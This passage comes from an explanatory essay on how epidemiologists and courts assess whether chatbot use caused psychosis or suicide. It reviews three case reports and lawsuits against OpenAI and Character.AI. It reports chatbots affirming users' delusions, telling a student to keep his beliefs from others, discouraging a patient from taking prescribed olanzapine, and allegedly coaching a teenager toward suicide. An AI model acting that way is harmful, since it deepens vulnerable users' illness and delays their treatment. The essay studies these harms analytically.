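The calculation so far assumes that chatbots prevent no psychosis. Suppose another 30% of users chat moderately, and that company or good advice lowers their incidence of psychosis by 5%. They would have about 3,600 fewer cases a year, so the net increase would be 8,400 instead of 12,000. If their incidence fell by 20%, chatbots would prevent 14,400 cases a year and the total would fall by 2,400, even though chatbots would still make 12,000 other people ill.

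Both the net figure and the separate figures are worth reporting. The net figure is relevant to whether there would be less psychosis without chatbots. But a company that could make long chats safer without losing the benefits of short ones should look at the 12,000.

A relative risk can also hide prevented cases within one group. If intensive use caused 15,000 cases among the 90 million and prevented 3,000 others, the relative risk would still be about 1.5.

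### People the attributable fraction misses

In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that the attributable fraction counts only the excess cases. It leaves out people who would have fallen ill in the same period anyway, even if the exposure contributed to the illness they actually had.

Some of these people would have fallen ill anyway, but later. Suppose 150 people in a group of intensive users have a first episode during a year, and 100 would have had one with lighter use, so the attributable fraction is a third. If the chats also brought forward 60 of those 100 episodes from the autumn to the spring of that year, the chatbot harmed 110 of the 150 patients, or 73%. The yearly totals, and the attributable fraction calculated from them, would be the same.

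Others would have fallen ill by another route. Without the chatbot, Daniel might have spent those nights on a forum whose members convinced him just as quickly that the timetables contained a message. He would then have been in hospital by the same day in May. The attributable fraction excludes him, although the chatbot did convince him. Excluding him is correct for a regulator who wants fewer cases, because a safer chatbot would not have kept him well. It is less satisfactory in court, where the makers of two dangerous products could each escape blame by pointing to the other.

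If a study is free of bias, (RR − 1)/RR is the smallest share of exposed cases in which the exposure could have played a part. Case counts alone are not enough to calculate the largest possible share.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized the question about Daniel as the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. It equals (RR − 1)/RR under two assumptions.

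The first assumption is that there is no confounding or reverse causation, so that intensive users would have had the same incidence as other people if they had used chatbots less. If their incidence would instead have been 33 episodes per 100,000, rather than the 26.6 seen in other people, the probability of necessity would be (39.9 − 33)/39.9, or about 17%, rather than the 33% calculated from the relative risk.

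The second assumption, called monotonicity, is that intensive use never prevents the illness in anyone. Without it, a relative risk of 1.5 shows only that the probability of necessity is at least 33%. In the example with 15,000 caused and 3,000 prevented cases, that probability is about 42%, because intensive use caused 15,000 of the roughly 36,000 cases. Incidence figures can't rule out even the implausible possibility that intensive use prevented all 24,000 cases that would otherwise have occurred and caused all 36,000 that did.

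The answer also depends on what "stayed well" means. Among the 150 patients above, the probability is a third if it means staying well until the end of the year and 73% if it means still being well on the day they actually fell ill.

### The rule that a relative risk must exceed 2

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Since (RR − 1)/RR is above 50% whenever the relative risk is above 2, some courts have used 2 as a threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law used this threshold for Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that families blamed for limb defects. The court also accepted that a plaintiff could combine a lower relative risk with other evidence.

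The threshold depends on both of Pearl's assumptions. It also assumes that bringing on an illness sooner does not count as causing it, and that the plaintiff resembles the average exposed person in the study. Each assumption can fail in either direction. A relative risk of 3 would not be evidence that a chatbot caused harm if it arose only because people in a prodrome used the chatbot more, as in the earlier example.

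Even when the relative risk is below 2, the chatbot can be the probable cause of a particular patient's illness. Suppose intensive use multiplies the risk by six in a tenth of intensive users, perhaps those who stop sleeping, and has no effect on the rest. If everyone started with the same risk, the overall relative risk is 1.5. Yet the chatbot caused five of every six cases in the sensitive tenth and none outside it. A patient therefore has a strong claim if his records show that he belongs to that tenth. The relative risk can also understate harm when the chatbot hastens illnesses that would have occurred anyway, as in the group where it harmed 73% of patients despite a relative risk of 1.5.

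The rule also produces odd totals when used alone. If the relative risk were 1.9, a company would owe nothing to 100 patients, even though it had made about 47 of them ill. If the relative risk were 2.1, it would have to compensate all 100, even though about 48 would have fallen ill anyway. A court could instead award each patient a share of the damages equal to the probability of necessity, but American courts rarely do this.

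### Five kinds of evidence about one patient

The probability of necessity for a large group is a starting point. Details about the patient can then raise or lower it.

*Timing* can rule out that the chats started the illness, but not that they made it worse.

A psychiatric history doesn't settle whether intensive chatbot use caused a person's illness. If intensive use multiplies everyone's incidence by 1.5, the probability of necessity is one third for people with or without such a history.

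A stronger competing cause can make it less likely that the chatbot was necessary for the harm, but how much less depends on how the two causes combine. Suppose intensive use doubles an ordinary person's yearly risk, adding 26.6 per 100,000, and that a patient had taken a drug that alone gave him a risk of 1,000 per 100,000. If the chatbot adds the same 26.6 to his risk, the probability that it was necessary is under 3%. If it doubles his risk too, the probability is 50%. A study of people who take no drugs cannot show which assumption is right.

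*Chat logs* can show not only who first raised an idea but also whether the patient acted on the chatbot's advice.

Recovery after stopping a drug, and relapse after restarting it, are standard evidence that the drug caused a side effect. With psychosis, though, doctors usually start medication, restore sleep and take the patient out of a stressful home in the same few days that the patient stops using the chatbot. Some episodes also end without treatment.

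### Three patients

Three published case reports show how much this evidence can vary between patients. The first patient was a Danish student in his twenties. His psychiatrists described his case in August 2026, and he has since graduated. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated the second, the 26-year-old woman in San Francisco who believed she could reach her dead brother. The third is the British man described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*.

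| | Danish student | San Francisco patient | British patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | None known, and none in the family | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no psychosis | None known, and none known in the family |
| Other possible causes | Thesis, serious illness in the family, foot injury | Lost sleep, prescribed stimulant, bereavement | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol, lost sleep |
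| Timing | Intensified his chats about three months before admission and visibly changed about a month later | Admitted hours after a sleepless night with the chatbot | Strange behaviour and long chats followed heavy drug use |
| Chatbot's replies | Supported and extended the delusions | Some warnings, then encouragement | Some sensible advice, but mostly affirmation |
| Afterwards | Improved while still using ChatGPT | Recovered on medication, then relapsed after several changes at once | Improved without drugs or ChatGPT, and with treatment and sleep |

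### The Danish student

Of the three cases, the Danish one is the strongest evidence for a catalyst effect. The student had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. About three months before his admission, he uploaded roughly 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He later told a journalist that the reply "felt as though it knew me". Over the next four weeks, as the chats grew more intense, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT validated these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

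He took no drugs, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night during the illness, so lost sleep is an unlikely explanation. But his family reported that he slept less on a trip eight weeks before his admission, when they first noticed a marked change in him. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

The upload came before the change his family noticed, which is consistent with a causal effect, but it could also have been an early sign of mania. Someone whose mood is rising may write more, find his own thoughts unusually significant and want them analysed. The request might equally have been sensible for a man under strain, with two parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses and another close relative dying. The upload would be evidence of early mania if people in that state upload their diaries much more often than other people do, but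 nobody has measured how often either group does it.

The diary might be better evidence on this question than the chat log. If the entries are dated, they show his state of mind before ChatGPT replied to them. Longer and more excited entries in the final weeks, or early hints of a special mission, would suggest that he was already falling ill. Ordinary entries up to the day of the upload would make that much less likely. His psychiatrists read the full chat log but do not describe what the diary contained. Smartwatch data could also help if it shows a change in sleep or activity before the upload.

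His recovery is hard to interpret. He kept talking to ChatGPT in hospital, where it continued to confirm his delusions, yet staff saw him improve within days. That appears to count against the idea that the chats were sustaining the illness. But he later said he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, although he never took the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. At seven months he was well and working full-time.

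The way this case came to light shows how selection affects which cases are counted. The patient had mentioned ChatGPT on arrival, but the emergency staff did not pursue it. About six months after discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that. A similar patient who missed the article would probably not be in the medical literature.

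His psychiatrists concede that they don't know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they "fully agree" with his view that he would not have fallen ill. That is too confident. Judging from the log, the chats likely shaped and strengthened his delusions. It is much less certain that he would otherwise have stayed well, because severe stress can precede a first manic episode and many people with bipolar disorder have no affected close relative. By the earlier estimate, coincidence alone would produce about 2,000 first episodes of psychosis a year during or just after a month of intensive use, and some of those patients would have a history as clean as his. A second manic episode without a chatbot would suggest an underlying bipolar disorder, though the chats could still have brought the first episode forward.

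### The San Francisco and British patients

The San Francisco patient had more possible causes, and they occurred close together. She was a medical professional who took a stimulant and an antidepressant, and she first used GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call. Her brother had been a software engineer, and she asked it whether he had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover, so the first strange idea in the published account was hers. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but then told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She was in hospital hours after another sleepless night.

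Pierre and colleagues conclude from the log that the chatbot clearly helped to form her delusions and was not merely their subject. They also see her relapse three months later as evidence for coincidence. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant, and she had slept badly while travelling. Any of these could have contributed.

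The British patient had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with other drugs, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. His psychiatrists consider the drugs the more likely cause of the onset and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

The evidence for a later harm is better. Emergency department doctors prescribed him the antipsychotic olanzapine. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. People with mania often refuse medication without any such advice, so this is not proof either, but the log and his stated reason are both evidence that the advice influenced him. A chatbot may have delayed treatment of an illness even if it had nothing to do with the illness starting.

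His care plan banned ChatGPT, and his delusions faded over the following weeks. The ban may have helped, but the medication, sleep and not using drugs may have helped too. He later stopped taking olanzapine and continued to improve.

### How lawyers argue causation

American courts usually divide causation into two questions: whether a product can cause this kind of harm, and whether it did so in this plaintiff. Courts would normally draw on epidemiology for the first, but nobody has yet measured a relative risk of psychosis or suicide from intensive chatbot use. Neither side can therefore use the threshold of 2 yet, and lawyers argue mainly from chat logs and personal histories. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that claims of negligence and wrongful death will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

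The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him (Fortune, 2025). They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the full chat history shows Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that Raine had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also blamed his misuse of the platform.

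His earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT did not start them. They also mean he was at higher risk than most teenagers and may have turned to the chatbot because of them. But, like an earlier illness in a patient with psychosis, they don't show that he would have come to the same harm without the chatbot.

The 100 referrals to help are also weaker evidence than they appear, because their effect depends on whether he followed them and on what else the chatbot wrote. A chatbot can recommend a helpline and, in the same conversation, make a person less likely to call it. The referrals seem more relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care than to what caused the death.

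Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. A defendant can also be liable for making an existing illness worse. A user's existing illness is therefore a complete defence only if it would have taken the same course without the chatbot. Otherwise it may reduce the damages.

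Plaintiffs make both catalyst and amplifier claims. Fortune reported that seven other suits pending against OpenAI in late 2025 alleged suicides or harmful delusions even in people with no earlier mental health problems. Such a claim is hard to check because mild mood disorders, lost sleep and heavy caffeine use can go unnoticed without a careful clinical history, as Pierre and colleagues point out. By contrast, Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He has to prove only that he would have been less ill without ChatGPT, not that he would have been healthy.

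One event can also raise more than one causal question. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was already mentally unstable, killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state lawsuit centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal one on whether it contributed to his suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The answers could differ, for example if the chatbot had strengthened his suspicions of his mother but he killed himself out of guilt. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. His ruling, reported in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, did not address what ChatGPT had caused.

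### Where the suits stand

The suits against Character.AI ended before a jury could consider causation. Megan Garcia filed the first over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company's main defences, which George Mason University (2026) reproduces, were that the chatbot's output was protected speech, that product liability law does not cover a service, and that the company had no legal duty to him. None of these depends on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several suits, including suits over two teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Tech Justice Law Project (2026) confirms that Garcia's was among them. A settlement is not evidence of causation, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of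 a trial.

Many of the suits against OpenAI are now before one judge in San Francisco, Ethan Schulman. The court brought together twelve of them in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). These steps organise the litigation and do not decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or illnesses.

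The growing number of lawsuits is weak evidence of the size of the risk, because lawyers choose cases with striking chat logs and publicity brings in more cases.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints list encouragement of delusions and suicide among the harms. But a state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product made any particular person ill, so these suits could succeed even if no family proves causation.
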